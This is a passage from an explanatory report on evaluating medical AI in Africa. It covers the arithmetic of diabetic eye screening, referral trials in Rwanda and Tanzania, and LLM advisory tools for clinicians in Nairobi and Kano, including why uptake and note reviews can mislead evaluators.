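The number of people treated is a product of several shares:

patients treated = cases × share with a usable test × sensitivity × share completing referral × share treated

Each share applies only to the people who completed the previous step. In an invented example, a programme is choosing between two tools to screen 10,000 people, 500 of whom have disease that needs treatment. Tool A is more accurate, but Tool B fails on fewer people, and its results reach patients in a way that persuades more of them to go to hospital.

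| People with disease (invented figures) | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Screened | 500 | 500 |
| Get a usable test | 400 (80%) | 475 (95%) |
| Tool flags | 380 (95%) | 413 (87%) |
| Complete the referral | 152 (40%) | 215 (52%) |
| Start treatment | 122 (80%) | 172 (80%) |

A buyer who compared only sensitivity would choose Tool A and treat 50 fewer people. Perfect sensitivity would raise the number of people treated with Tool A only from 122 to 128. Increasing its share of completed referrals from 40% to 52%, with nothing else changed, would raise the number treated to 158.

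Accuracy still affects how many people are treated. Each extra percentage point of sensitivity leads to treatment for about 1.3 more patients with Tool A and 2.0 more with Tool B, because more of the people found with Tool B go on to treatment. Better software therefore helps more patients in a programme whose other steps work. A large difference in accuracy can also outweigh better follow-through to treatment. If Tool B's sensitivity fell below about 62%, fewer people would be treated with it than with Tool A.

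The formula assumes that nobody with a failed test gets treated, although a clinic may refer those people as a precaution. It also assumes that the steps are independent, but people with worse eyesight may be more likely to make the journey.

### What needless referrals do to a small hospital

The formula leaves out the 9,500 people without disease. If all of them get a usable result, 950 are referred needlessly at 90% specificity and 475 at 95%.

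Suppose the only eye clinic in the area can see ten new patients a week, or 520 a year, and 52% of the people referred attend, as with Tool B. At 95% specificity, about 247 people without disease and 215 with it arrive, and the clinic can see them all. At 90% specificity, 494 people without disease arrive, for a total of 709. If the clinic sees people in order of arrival, only about 158 of the 215 with disease get an appointment that year, and about 126 start treatment instead of 172, which removes almost all of Tool B's advantage. A programme that persuades more patients to attend therefore needs better specificity or more appointments than one with lower attendance.

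Real eye software can do worse than 90%. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (2026) describes a test of four commercial systems on photographs of 689 people from a screening programme in Kilimanjaro, northern Tanzania. Sensitivity ranged from 83.9% to 93.7% and specificity from 70.3% to 79.0%. The most sensitive system had the lowest specificity, and the least sensitive had the highest. Among 9,500 people without disease, those specificities would mean roughly 2,000 to 2,800 needless referrals. As with the TB software in Uganda, specificity might be higher in ordinary screening, because more than half of the 689 people had disease that needed referral.

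### The same software, told sooner

The invented figures for completed referrals, 40% and 52%, are close to those from RAIDERS, a trial in Rwanda published in 2022. It was an early randomised test of whether an immediate AI result changes what patients do. According to *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* (Ansari, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), the team screened 827 people with diabetes, and the software flagged 275 of them, about a third, for referral.

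Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues (2026) then divided these 275 people at random, as they report in *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways*. One group of 136 got the software's result at once, on a report colour-coded by severity. The other 139 waited three to five days for a human to grade their photographs, then got their referral advice by text message and phone. In the immediate group, 51.5% completed the referral, compared with 39.6% in the delayed group. People in the immediate group also went sooner.

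The software had selected the patients in both groups, so better detection cannot explain this gap. The groups differed in when and how patients got their results. According to Fierce Biotech, the researchers thought that an immediate result let staff show patients a picture of their own retina and explain why further care mattered while they were still in the clinic. Some patients could also see an ophthalmologist the same day, which saved them a second trip. Because the immediate group got both a faster result and this conversation, the trial cannot show how much each contributed to the gain.

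The statistical evidence is fairly weak. The p-value of 0.048 means that if the timing made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in 21. If one fewer person in the immediate group had gone to the hospital, the p-value would have been about 0.06. The odds ratio was 1.62 (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 2.61), so the true effect could be anything from almost nothing to a large improvement. Adjusting for patients' characteristics gives a slightly stronger result, an odds ratio of 1.73 (interval 1.04 to 2.87), according to *Eye care interventions that reduce access inequities*, a review of programmes in LMICs.

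Ciku Mathenge, who led the trial, was a medical adviser to Orbis International, an eye-care charity. *Early Detection of Glaucoma and Diabetic Retinopathy in Low-Resource Settings* notes that Orbis gives clinicians in LMICs free access to Cybersight AI, the system the trial used. Mathenge said the findings "prove" that AI screening is effective, which is too strong a claim for a single trial with this p-value.

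### How much of the gain needs software

Later studies mostly found an effect in the same direction as RAIDERS, but its size varied. Leigh and colleagues pooled six studies from the United States, Rwanda, Thailand and China and found that patients in AI-assisted programmes were 1.89 times as likely to complete a referral (interval 1.18 to 3.03). They rated the certainty of the evidence as low because the results varied so much.

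The largest gains came from two American studies, whose results are a poor guide for a ministry in Africa. In both, the comparison group was people with diabetes whom clinics had sent for an eye examination without screening them first. Someone who has just learned of possible eye damage has a much better reason to attend than someone following routine advice, so these studies compared different kinds of patient as well as different systems. In the four studies that compared AI with human grading, the gain was about 12 to 24 percentage points. It was smaller where most patients already attended, as in Thailand.

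Cheaper measures can also raise attendance. *Eye care interventions that reduce access inequities* describes a randomised trial in rural China in which two automated text messages in the week before the appointment raised attendance from 14.0% to 42.9%. The gain was larger than in RAIDERS, and no AI read the photographs, but more than half of the patients still did not attend. *From Algorithm to Care*, a review of glaucoma screening, reports that helping people in New York to arrange and reach their first glaucoma examination raised attendance from 38.1% to 51.8%, almost the same gain as in RAIDERS.

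A fair trial of eye software would therefore give the comparison group good reminders too. Leigh and colleagues also point out that a trained grader at the clinic, or a specialist on a live video link, could give an immediate result without AI. This is hard to arrange where graders are scarce, and there software has the practical advantage that patients can discuss their result the same day. Reminders and software could also work together, since a text message does not help a patient who has not yet had a result.

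### Bringing software into the Kilimanjaro programme

Tanzania has 0.8 ophthalmologists per million people, compared with a global average of 31.7. From 2010, a mobile team visited diabetes clinics in the Kilimanjaro region, photographed patients' retinas and carried the photographs on a laptop to the eye department at Kilimanjaro Christian Medical Centre, the referral hospital. A doctor training in ophthalmology graded them, usually two to four weeks after screening, and the programme then contacted patients by phone or text.

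Only 42% of the people the programme referred went to the hospital. Cleland, Bascaran and colleagues (2024) explain some of the reasons in *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania*. Tanzania has no widely available postal service, and many older and poorer patients have little or no access to a phone, so the programme could not reach some of them. In interviews with 300 patients, people were more likely to have gone if they knew that the disease was treatable or knew where the hospital was. Patients can learn both facts from an explanation in the clinic.

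Choosing the software took some care. Cleland, Makupa and colleagues (2024), in *Implementing an artificial intelligence system into a diabetic eye screening programme*, describe what the team required:

- American or European regulatory approval, because Tanzania had no approval process of its own for such tools, and a licence that covered the programme's camera.
- The ability to work without the internet. The team knew about the slow uploads in Google's Thai clinics, and rural hospitals in Tanzania often have poor connections.
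- Analysis inside the country. Tanzanian law forbids sending patients' images abroad without a formal agreement, and most products analyse images on remote servers. Some companies worry that a thief who took a local laptop would get their code.
- Published results from an African population, because no licensed product had been trained on African data.

Only one product, SELENA+ from the Singaporean company EyRIS, met all these conditions. The company installed it remotely on the programme's laptop in two to three hours, and the programme's medical photographer learned to use it in under an hour. The photographer drags the pictures into a window and within seconds sees whether the patient needs referral.

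A bigger change was that the photographer, who had not counselled patients before, now had to explain the result, answer questions and tell people whether they needed to go to hospital. Cleland and colleagues consider this shift of responsibility about as important as the software's accuracy. Mathur and colleagues fear that tools which do specialists' work will weaken the workforce. In this case, a non-specialist gained a larger clinical role when software took over grading, though nobody has measured how well the photographer counsels patients or what other work the counselling displaced.

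SELENA+ also looks only for diabetic retinopathy. A human grader who saw signs of glaucoma in the same photograph would normally refer the patient, but the software would not. Most people in the programme are over 50 and many have other eye diseases, so Cleland and colleagues doubt that it can run without human graders yet. *Screening for diabetic retinopathy at a health centre in South Africa* supports their concern. It reports the diagnoses of 25 people whom an optometrist had referred to an ophthalmologist, of whom eleven had glaucoma, seven had cataracts and only seven had diabetic retinopathy.

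SELENA+'s accuracy in Zambia did not fully carry over to Kilimanjaro either. Its sensitivity was 92% in both places, but its specificity was 89% in Zambia and 73% in the 2026 comparison on Kilimanjaro photographs. If 22.5% of people screened needed referral, as the researchers assumed when planning their trial, then among 1,000 people the software would correctly refer about 207 and needlessly refer about 210. At the Zambian specificity, it would needlessly refer about 85.

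### The Tanzanian trial

The randomised trial that followed enrolled adults with diabetes between March 2023 and August 2024, according to its public registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania* (2023). Three charities funded the trial. Half of the participants got the software's result immediately, followed by face-to-face counselling. The other half followed the programme's usual routine, in which a resident graded the photographs and staff later phoned or texted. Both groups were supposed to hear the same counselling script, which the team had prepared after discussions with local patients, so any difference in attendance should not be due to wording.

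British graders who did not know the other results decided which participants needed referral. People with unreadable photographs also counted as needing referral. Cleland and colleagues planned to count how many of all these people reached the hospital's eye clinic within eight weeks. This measure includes people whom the software or the resident wrongly cleared, so it combines sensitivity and attendance, as the formula does. The research assistant who recorded attendance did not know which group each patient was in.

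The results appeared in *The Lancet Global Health* in October 2026. The trial covered 2,378 people at 24 hospitals, according to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's announcement, *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026).

| People who needed referral | Software and immediate counselling | Usual routine |
|---|---|---|
| Attended within eight weeks | 35.9% | 18.2% |
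| Average time from screening to attendance | 10.9 days | 36.9 days |

The gap is 17.7 percentage points, which is larger than in Rwanda. If each group included about 266 people who needed referral, as the researchers had planned, the margin of error would put the gap between about 10 and 25 points. Chance is therefore a much less likely explanation than it was in RAIDERS.

The International Centre for Eye Health's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs* suggests that the way patients heard their results partly explains the difference. The trial could not isolate this effect, because the groups also differed in who read the photographs and how long patients waited. More accurate reading might explain some of the difference, but improving the software further would add little. If the software caught 92% of the people who needed referral, as it did in the separate comparison, about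 39% of those it flagged went to hospital. At that rate of attendance, catching everyone who needed referral would have raised the trial's figure only from 35.9% to about 39%.

Nearly two-thirds of the people who needed a specialist did not see one within eight weeks, even with the software. Attendance seems lower than the 42% in the old programme, but that figure covered only people whom graders had referred, while the trial also counted those whom graders had missed. The eight-week limit may also exaggerate the software's benefit, because some people in the usual group heard their results only after three or four weeks and may have gone to the hospital after the eight weeks. The researchers chose eight weeks partly to allow for this delay. In one of the American studies that Leigh and colleagues reviewed, attendance rose from 32.6% at three months to 55.4% at a year.

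The trial was too small to show whether the software led to more treatment or better sight. Residents also graded everyone's photographs, and a senior grader reviewed any case in which the resident saw disease and the software did not. If the senior grader agreed with the resident, the team contacted the patient. A routine programme might drop this safeguard to save money.

Tanzania's health ministry, which collaborated on the study, has committed to using AI in diabetic eye screening in several regions. It has good reason to, since the software was part of a package that roughly doubled attendance in the trial. But the same few ophthalmologists would then have to see about twice as many patients with disease, along with everyone the software refers unnecessarily. The ministry should count the available specialist appointments in a region before introducing the software there.

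### What a clinic should record

A clinic needs a number for every term in the formula, because a fall in any of them cuts the number of people treated.

| Step | What to record | What a poor figure may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | People eligible and people screened | Clinic days or travel costs keep people away |
| Usable test | People without a result, and the reason | Poor light, a faulty camera or cataract |
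| Result | Share of people who hear it before leaving, and days until the others hear | Slow grading or wrong phone numbers |
| Referral | People referred, with their distance from the hospital | The threshold sends more people than the hospital can see |
| Attendance | Share seen at fixed times, such as two weeks, eight weeks and one year | Cost, distance, or a poor explanation |
| Diagnosis | Share of arrivals who have the disease, and other diseases found | Low specificity, or a tool that looks for too little |
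| Treatment | Share of people advised to have treatment who start it, and days until they do | Broken equipment, fees, or fear of the procedure |

The clinic can get every term except sensitivity from these records, so it still needs a specialist to read a random sample of the negatives.

Leigh and colleagues recommend the fixed times because studies have counted attendance over periods from two weeks to a year, which makes their percentages hard to compare. Clinics should also state which group a percentage covers. With Tool A in the invented example, 40% of the people flagged completed their referral, but only 30% of everyone with the disease did.

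An overall attendance rate can hide groups that often miss their referrals. *From Algorithm to Care* describes a glaucoma programme in Odisha, in eastern India, that did not use AI. Of the 261 people it referred from community sites, 58.2% attended, compared with 96.0% of the 1,958 referred from within its own base hospital. The combined rate would have been about 92%, which would have hidden the low attendance from community sites. In Rwanda, men's odds of completing the referral were about twice women's. A clinic should therefore separate its figures at least by sex and by where it screened people.

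The hardest figures to get are those from the receiving hospital. In the South African study, researchers could confirm attendance for only 25 of the 79 people referred, so actual attendance could have been anywhere from 32% to 100%. The Tanzanian trial took attendance from the hospital's electronic records. If a hospital has no electronic records, the clinic can number each referral slip, keep a list matching numbers to patients, and phone the hospital every month to ask which of those patients have arrived and which have started treatment.

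## Measuring what clinicians do with the advice

An eye-screening programme can count the patients who reach the hospital. Clinicians' responses to an advisory tool are harder to measure, because rejecting the advice can be as right as following it. Two studies of LLM tools, in Nairobi and in the Nigerian city of Kano, recorded what clinicians did with advice in the first half of 2025. In both places, reviewers who read the notes thought the tool had improved care. In Kano, physicians also examined the patients and saw almost no improvement in care.

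### AI Consult inside a visit

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes AI Consult, the advisory tool at Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi and records more than 1,000 visits a day. The clinical officer types notes into the EMR as usual. Whenever the officer finishes one of five fields (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines) and moves on, the EMR automatically sends everything typed so far to an LLM. The reply takes under three seconds on average and includes a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action.

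Green means no concern and appears as a tick. Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a ringing bell, which the officer may open or ignore. Red means a danger to the patient and opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, though the officer may then leave the plan unchanged.

In one visit, an officer had prescribed metronidazole, an antibiotic that also kills some parasites, to a 17-month-old with diarrhoea. A red alert pointed out that the stool test in the notes had found no parasites, and the officer removed the drug. In another visit, described in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, the clinical officer Vyonne Njeri thought a four-month-old had a cold. A yellow alert noted the baby's fast heart rate and advised her to check his heart. She went back to examine him and heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist later confirmed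 a heart defect.

The model was GPT-4o, a general-purpose LLM from OpenAI, with no extra medical training. Penda gave it long written instructions that covered Kenyan disease patterns, national guidelines, Penda's own rules and example notes for each colour. Models that reason for longer do better on hard medical questions, but Penda judged that their advice would arrive after the officer had already decided.

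### Versions that clinicians did not use

AI Consult followed two earlier attempts. In 2019 and 2020, Penda put decision trees for some common conditions into the EMR. Adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year, though other quality work was under way at the same time. But the trees covered few of the problems patients brought.

The first LLM version, in February 2024, covered everything but gave feedback only when the officer clicked a button in the middle of the visit and chose what to get feedback on. Penda's quality team reviewed 100 of its replies, rated 85 of them 4 or 5 out of 5, and found none harmful. Yet officers used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. An evaluation of the replies alone would have missed both problems.

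Penda then rebuilt the tool to run automatically and had to decide when it should run. At first, the tool called the model when the officer sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had usually explained the plan to the patient, and taking it back was awkward. Running the check each time the officer left a field solved this but created a new fault. Acknowledging a red alert counted as leaving a field, so the software checked half-written notes and produced another red alert. Engineers found this fault in testing and fixed it.

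Penda also had to change what triggered a red alert. Early instructions produced red alerts for missing details of the patient's history. Those details were reasonable to ask for, but collecting all of them would have changed the officers' work too much, so Penda relaxed the rule and kept red alerts for missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse. The first design also showed nothing when all was well, so officers sat waiting in case an alert was coming. They stopped waiting once the tool showed a green tick.

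One fault appeared only after the launch, when many clinics began calling the model at once and replies arrived late. Penda's staff noticed the delays while watching officers at every clinic, and engineers rewrote the code. Most of these repairs changed when and how advice appeared and had little to do with the model's medical knowledge.

### Fifteen clinics in Nairobi

Penda and OpenAI studied the new version from 30 January to 18 April 2025, in the 15 clinics in Nairobi County. Penda randomly gave half the clinical officers in each clinic access to the tool. The analysis covered nearly 40,000 visits, to 57 officers with the tool and 49 without. For officers without it, the software silently logged the alerts they would have seen.

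A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, then read the notes of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which officers had the tool. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The error rates below are calculated from the published effects for the main period, which began on 1 March.

| Type of error | Visits with an error, without and with the tool | Relative fall, main period | Relative fall, first month |
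|---|---|---|---|
| History | 28% and 19% | 32% | 17% |
| Tests | 35% and 31% | 10% | 14% |
| Diagnosis | 35% and 29% | 16% | 6% (could be chance) |
| Treatment | 57% and 49% | 13% | 4% (could be chance) |

In the main period there was one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. These are large effects for a tool that comments on every kind of illness. Even with the tool, the physicians found a treatment error in about half of the visits, but their standard was strict: any antibiotic without a documented reason counted as an error.

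Korom and colleagues estimate that the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year at Penda and treatment errors in 29,000. These figures assume the effect applies to all 400,000 annual visits, but only about 60% of visits during the study were of the kind they analysed. Most of the others were for things like laboratory tests or over-the-counter medicine, where officers generally write no notes for the tool to check. Applying the effect to only 60% of visits gives fairer estimates of about 13,000 and 17,000.

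The physicians often disagreed on whether there was an error. Two of them rated the same notes in 1,387 visits, and their agreement scored between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement would tend to hide a real difference between the groups rather than create one.

A more serious problem is that the physicians could judge only what the officers had written. Officers with the tool wrote longer notes, with a median of about 600 characters by the end of the study, compared with 490 for the others. If an officer asked about a fever but didn't write down the answer, the physicians would count a gap in the history, and AI Consult prompts officers to fill such gaps. This is consistent with history-taking improving the most. The gains in treatment are harder to explain this way, because when an officer deletes a prescription, the patient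 doesn't take the drug. The improvement was therefore probably partly in care and partly in the record, but the ratings cannot separate the two.

Two OpenAI models also rated the notes, and their ratings showed larger falls in treatment errors (19% and 22%) than the physicians' ratings did. One possible reason, according to Korom and colleagues, is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people work to satisfy it. The officers had already received feedback from an LLM on what their notes should include, and another LLM then rated those notes.

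OpenAI also had an interest in the result. It made the model, paid for the study, selected the physicians who rated the notes and took part in the analysis and reporting. Other authors work for Penda, which developed the tool. However, the physicians did not know which group each note came from, and the article openly reports its disappointing results. Independent evidence is still more persuasive. Agweyu and colleagues later ran a randomised trial at Penda and again found better notes but no significant fall in treatment failure.

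The tool's effect on visit length is uncertain. Officers with the tool spent a median of 16.4 minutes on a visit, compared with 13.0 for those without it, a difference that would add more than two hours of work over 40 patients. In the later trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups.

Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients treated by officers with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. Their answers may also be a poor guide to the quality of care. In a separate analysis, 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines went elsewhere for more care, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Some patients probably came for an antibiotic and were satisfied once they had it.

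Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, and reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm. Two of the reports concerned deaths, one in each group, and the software had produced red alerts for both patients. One, a young adult with chest pain, saw an officer who did not have the tool and so could not see the alerts. The other, an infant with low oxygen, came in the first month, when red alerts did not always appear on the screen.

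### Switching the tool on and coaching people to use it

Penda tracked the "left in red" rate to see what officers did with alerts. This is the share of visits in which the last check of any field was still red. If an officer fixes the problem, the next check usually comes back yellow or green. The tool was in every record, but only one group of officers could see it. In the first month, officers had some initial training but no further encouragement. The rate was between 35% and 40% in both groups at first, so officers who could see the tool behaved much like those who could not.

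From March, Penda trained the officers as well as working on the software. A respected colleague in each clinic coached the others every week, and teaching sessions covered real cases in which a red alert had improved care. Managers told each officer their left-in-red rate and how it ranked against their peers, which surprised many of them. Managers also coached officers to write notes during the visit, because some had been finishing them after the patient left for the pharmacy. The left-in-red rate fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest.

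Korom and colleagues conclude that coaching was essential, and the timing of the improvement supports this. But every officer with the tool got the coaching in the same weeks, after a month of practice and after engineers had made the replies faster and the alerts more reliable. The coaching, the practice and the engineering changes could each explain part of the improvement. Giving some randomly chosen clinics the tool without the coaching would have shown how much the coaching added.

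The left-in-red rate also became a target. It is somewhat related to quality, because physicians found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits that ended with a red diagnosis, 35% that ended yellow and 21% that ended green. For tests, the error rates were similar across colours, at 29% for red, 33% for yellow and 31% for green. The physicians also found treatment errors in 34% of visits where the last check on treatment was green. A clinic could therefore reduce its left-in-red rate to zero and still treat about a third of its patients wrongly by the physicians' standard.

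### First drafts

Officers might have been relying on the alerts to catch their mistakes, or learning from the alerts. Korom and colleagues tried to tell which by looking at how often the first check in any field was red. This rate fell from 45% to 35% during the study among officers with the tool, but stayed between 45% and 50% among the others. For treatment alone, the fall was about 10 to 15 percentage points. The comparison is a good one because, with the silent alerts, a change in the model's instructions would have affected both groups.

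An earlier alert about the history could have led an officer to write a better first prescription, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because first drafts of the history improved too. Officers said in the survey that the tool was teaching them, and one had noticed better notes even among colleagues who did not have it.

However, a red first check can mean either that the officer made a clinical mistake or that they have not typed in the vital signs. Red rates could therefore fall because officers learned better medicine or because they learned what to enter to avoid a red alert. Only a test with the tool switched off can show whether they gained or lost skill. The tenth of officers who left the most alerts in red got worse again towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect that they had stopped paying attention.

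### Two plans for every patient in Kano

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that used more than notes. It took place in two private clinics run by EHA Clinics in Kano, with 21 community health extension workers. The Gates Foundation and the World Bank funded it, and one of the researchers works for EHA Clinics.

Each of the 660 patients went through the same steps:

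1. A health worker saw the patient and wrote a plan with a diagnosis, tests and prescriptions.
2. An LLM sent comments on the plan through the clinic's EMR, and the worker wrote a revised plan.
3. A physician saw the same patient afresh, made an independent plan and gave the actual treatment. Neither of the worker's plans affected the patient's care.
4. Research staff offered tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, unless the physician had already ordered them.
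5. The physician, now knowing the test results, rated the worker's two plans without being told which came after the advice.

For the first few weeks, a software error always showed physicians the earlier plan first. Abaluck and colleagues therefore analyzed the physicians' ratings only for the 491 patients who came after the error was fixed, and there are usable ratings for about 450 of them. Three academic physicians from Kano also reviewed the notes of 59 patients, with two reviewers for each patient.

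After reading the advice, the workers changed the prescriptions in 54% of plans, the diagnosis in 41% and the tests in 33%. They said it had helped them give better care to 95% of patients, and everyone who answered the final survey wanted to keep using it.

| Measure | Before advice | After advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with an error, according to academic reviewers (59 selected patients) | 63% | 48% |
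| Plans with an error, according to the physicians who examined the same 59 patients | 93% | 90% (could be chance) |
| Plans with an error, according to the examining physicians, all rated patients | 64% | 63% (could be chance) |
| Positive laboratory results for which the worker had ordered the test | 19 of 79 | 20 of 79 |

The examining physicians did see small gains. The share of plans that lacked a needed medicine fell by 2.5 percentage points from 38%, and the share that lacked care instructions fell by 2.2 points from 41%. But the number of tests that the physicians thought useless rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients. They saw no change in how often a diagnosis was missing or wrong.

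The gap between the two groups of reviewers is the most important result for anyone judging a tool. The researchers picked the 59 patients for a large expected harm or a large change between the plans, not at random. That explains why the examining physicians found so many errors, but not why the groups disagreed, since both rated the same plans for the same patients. When Abaluck and colleagues looked through the cases, much of the difference seemed to come from people with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academic reviewers thought the extra treatment the LLM had prompted would do these patients a lot of good, and the examining physicians did not.

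It is unclear which group was right. The academic reviewers had more training and may have given proper weight to strokes that would happen years later. The examining physicians had talked to the patients and may have doubted that someone who came in with a sore knee would start and keep taking blood pressure tablets. But most studies of these tools measure quality by reviewing notes alone, and that method would have shown a clear success.

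### What the laboratory tests showed

The laboratory results do not depend on anyone's opinion of a plan. The counts below exclude patients with unknown results and treat people without relevant symptoms as negative.

| Tests ordered (positive results among them) | Worker before advice | Worker after advice | Physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria, 15 positive | 313 (13) | 290 (12) | 138 (9) |
| Urinary infection, 15 positive | 27 (2) | 41 (3) | 14 (3) |
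| Anaemia, 49 positive | 41 (4) | 65 (5) | 20 (4) |

The advice cut some needless malaria tests, a worthwhile saving in a dry season when under 3% of patients had malaria. It also led workers to order 38 more tests for the other two conditions, which found two more cases. Treatment did not become more appropriate for any of the three conditions.

Good advice can lead to a worse plan, as it did in the one malaria case that dropped out after the advice. The LLM had told the worker to confirm a positive malaria test before starting treatment, but the worker deleted the test from the plan and kept the drug. A count of changed plans would include this as a response to the advice.

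The physicians are not a perfect standard either. They ordered the right test for only 16 of the 79 positive results, fewer than the workers did, though the physicians ordered less than half as many tests. Most of the cases they missed were anaemia, which causes vague symptoms such as tiredness.

### Choosing between good and bad advice

An advisory tool is supposed to be safe because a clinician can reject bad advice. To test this, Abaluck and colleagues used another LLM, GPT-5, to compare each recommendation with the physician's plan. The tool recommended 3.8 changes per patient. Of these, 53% would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the direction of the rest was unclear.

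The workers followed 34% of the recommendations overall. They were only slightly more likely to follow recommendations that moved towards the physician's plan (37%) than those that moved away from it (34%). They distinguished between the two better for prescriptions, following 52% of the recommendations that agreed with the physician and 35% of those that did not. For tests, they followed nearly equal shares, 48% and 45%.

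The workers' notes caused part of the problem. When the researchers replaced a worker's record of symptoms and examination with the physician's and ran the LLM again, its suggestions about tests improved, but it still made more than one recommendation per patient that moved away from the physician's plan. Better notes would therefore help a little, but the model cannot see the patient and would still depend on what someone else noticed.

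At Penda the opposite problem seems to have been more common. In Agweyu and colleagues' later trial, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers fully followed 19.5% of the alerts, partly followed 57.3% and ignored the rest. The panel thought the officer's decision was unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

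However, the panel was reading records, and an officer may know something that the record leaves out. In the 2025 survey, one officer complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after documenting that the patient was vomiting and could not keep tablets down. Njeri told NPR that she found the advice helpful about half the time and seldom wrong. Some of those overrides might have looked sensible if a physician had examined the same patients, as happened in Kano.

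The two clinics need different remedies. Coaching clinicians to follow the advice should help in the clinic where they ignore sound advice. In the clinic where a third of the recommendations are wrong, the same coaching would cause two bad changes for every three good ones.

These comparisons have limits. The Kano tool was a prototype that gave feedback only once, after the plan was finished, while Penda had spent a year fitting its tool to the visit. The workers in Kano knew that a physician would treat the patient next, and they said they would normally have referred 77% of the patients to one. Newer models have since surpassed those used in both studies. A better model should give fewer bad recommendations, but it would not by itself supply the missing observations or make workers better at choosing between suggestions.

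### Why high uptake can mislead

Mathur and colleagues recommend judging tools by their fit with clinical work. Someone who does so would naturally ask whether people use the tool, whether they like it and whether their records improve. In Kano all three looked excellent, but the examining physicians and the laboratory detected hardly any gain. Good results on uptake can therefore mislead a buyer, as a high AUC can.

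In an invented example, three clinics each receive 100 alerts, 60 of them correct and 40 mistaken. The right response is to follow a correct alert and reject a mistaken one.

| Clinic | Sound alerts followed, of 60 | Mistaken alerts followed, of 40 | Uptake | Right responses, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 5 | 50% | 80 |
| B | 30 | 20 | 50% | 50 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 100% | 60 |

Clinics A and B have the same uptake, but clinicians in B are guessing. Clinic C has the highest uptake but does worse than A. Evaluators can't tell these clinics apart unless they know which alerts were sound.

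Measures of satisfaction have a similar weakness. Workers in Kano reported an error by the LLM for only 0.5% of patients, yet 10 of the 18 who answered the question in the final survey agreed that it made errors. Having to fill in an explanation probably discouraged them from reporting errors during visits. At Penda, everyone with the tool who answered the survey said that it improved the quality of care, but 37% of those with access did not answer. The data from the thumbs-up button are also incomplete, since officers rated only 12.5% of the replies, and 94.5% of those ratings were positive.

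Low uptake can still show that a tool has failed, because a tool can't help patients if clinicians don't open it. Penda redesigned AI Consult because it learned that the first version went unused in 40% of visits. Showing that a tool works requires measures other than uptake.

### Measures that are harder to mislead

An independent examination is the best check on the whole plan. A second clinician sees the patient without reading the first one's notes, decides what should happen, and then rates the first plan without knowing whether the tool contributed to it. This lets the rater notice what the first clinician failed to ask. The blinding may not be complete. When physicians in Kano guessed which plan came after the advice, they were right 58% of the time, and they tended to prefer the plan they thought had come after it. Allowing for their guesses barely changed the results, but evaluators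 should record raters' guesses so they can check this.

Re-examining patients takes a lot of a physician's time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment errors from 57% to 49%, as at Penda, a clinic network would need to re-examine about 600 patients whose clinicians had the tool and 600 whose clinicians did not. At 20 patients a day, that is 60 working days for one physician. The network would need somewhat more patients than this, because visits to the same clinician resemble each other. A study needs fewer patients if clinicians write a plan for each one before and after seeing the advice, as in Kano, but this slows the visit and cannot show how clinicians behave when they are actually treating patients.

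Laboratory results are cheaper and depend less on opinion, but they cover only conditions that have a simple test. Researchers must also test patients whom the clinician did not think of testing. Otherwise they will not find the missed cases, just as TB cases go uncounted when people with low X-ray scores are not tested. In Kano, researchers tested this way and found that workers had ordered only a quarter of the tests that came back positive, with or without the advice. A study of malaria advice should also include the months when malaria is common.

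The third measure is whether clinicians were right to follow or override each alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed how often clinicians overrode drug warnings and whether the overrides were appropriate. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) judged both the warning and the physician's response, information that the invented clinics lack. A clinic can collect it by having two experienced clinicians review a random sample of 100 alerts a month, both yellow and red. They should also review some visits in which the tool raised no concern, because reviewing only alerts will not find the problems that the tool missed.

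Reviewers should see the patient, or at least phone the clinician to ask why they overrode the advice, before calling the override unjustified. The reasons help identify what to fix. If clinicians rejected an alert because the recommended drug was out of stock, the model's instructions need changing. If they closed the pop-up without reading it, there are probably too many pop-ups.

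## Measuring patient outcomes and cost

Reviewers who read notes in Nairobi thought AI Consult had improved care, but notes can't show whether patients recovered. From 22 April to 16 July 2025, Agweyu and colleagues ran a randomised trial of AI Consult at Penda, one of the first to test whether a generative AI tool improves patients' health. *Nature Medicine* published the results on 26 June 2026.

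### The trial at Penda

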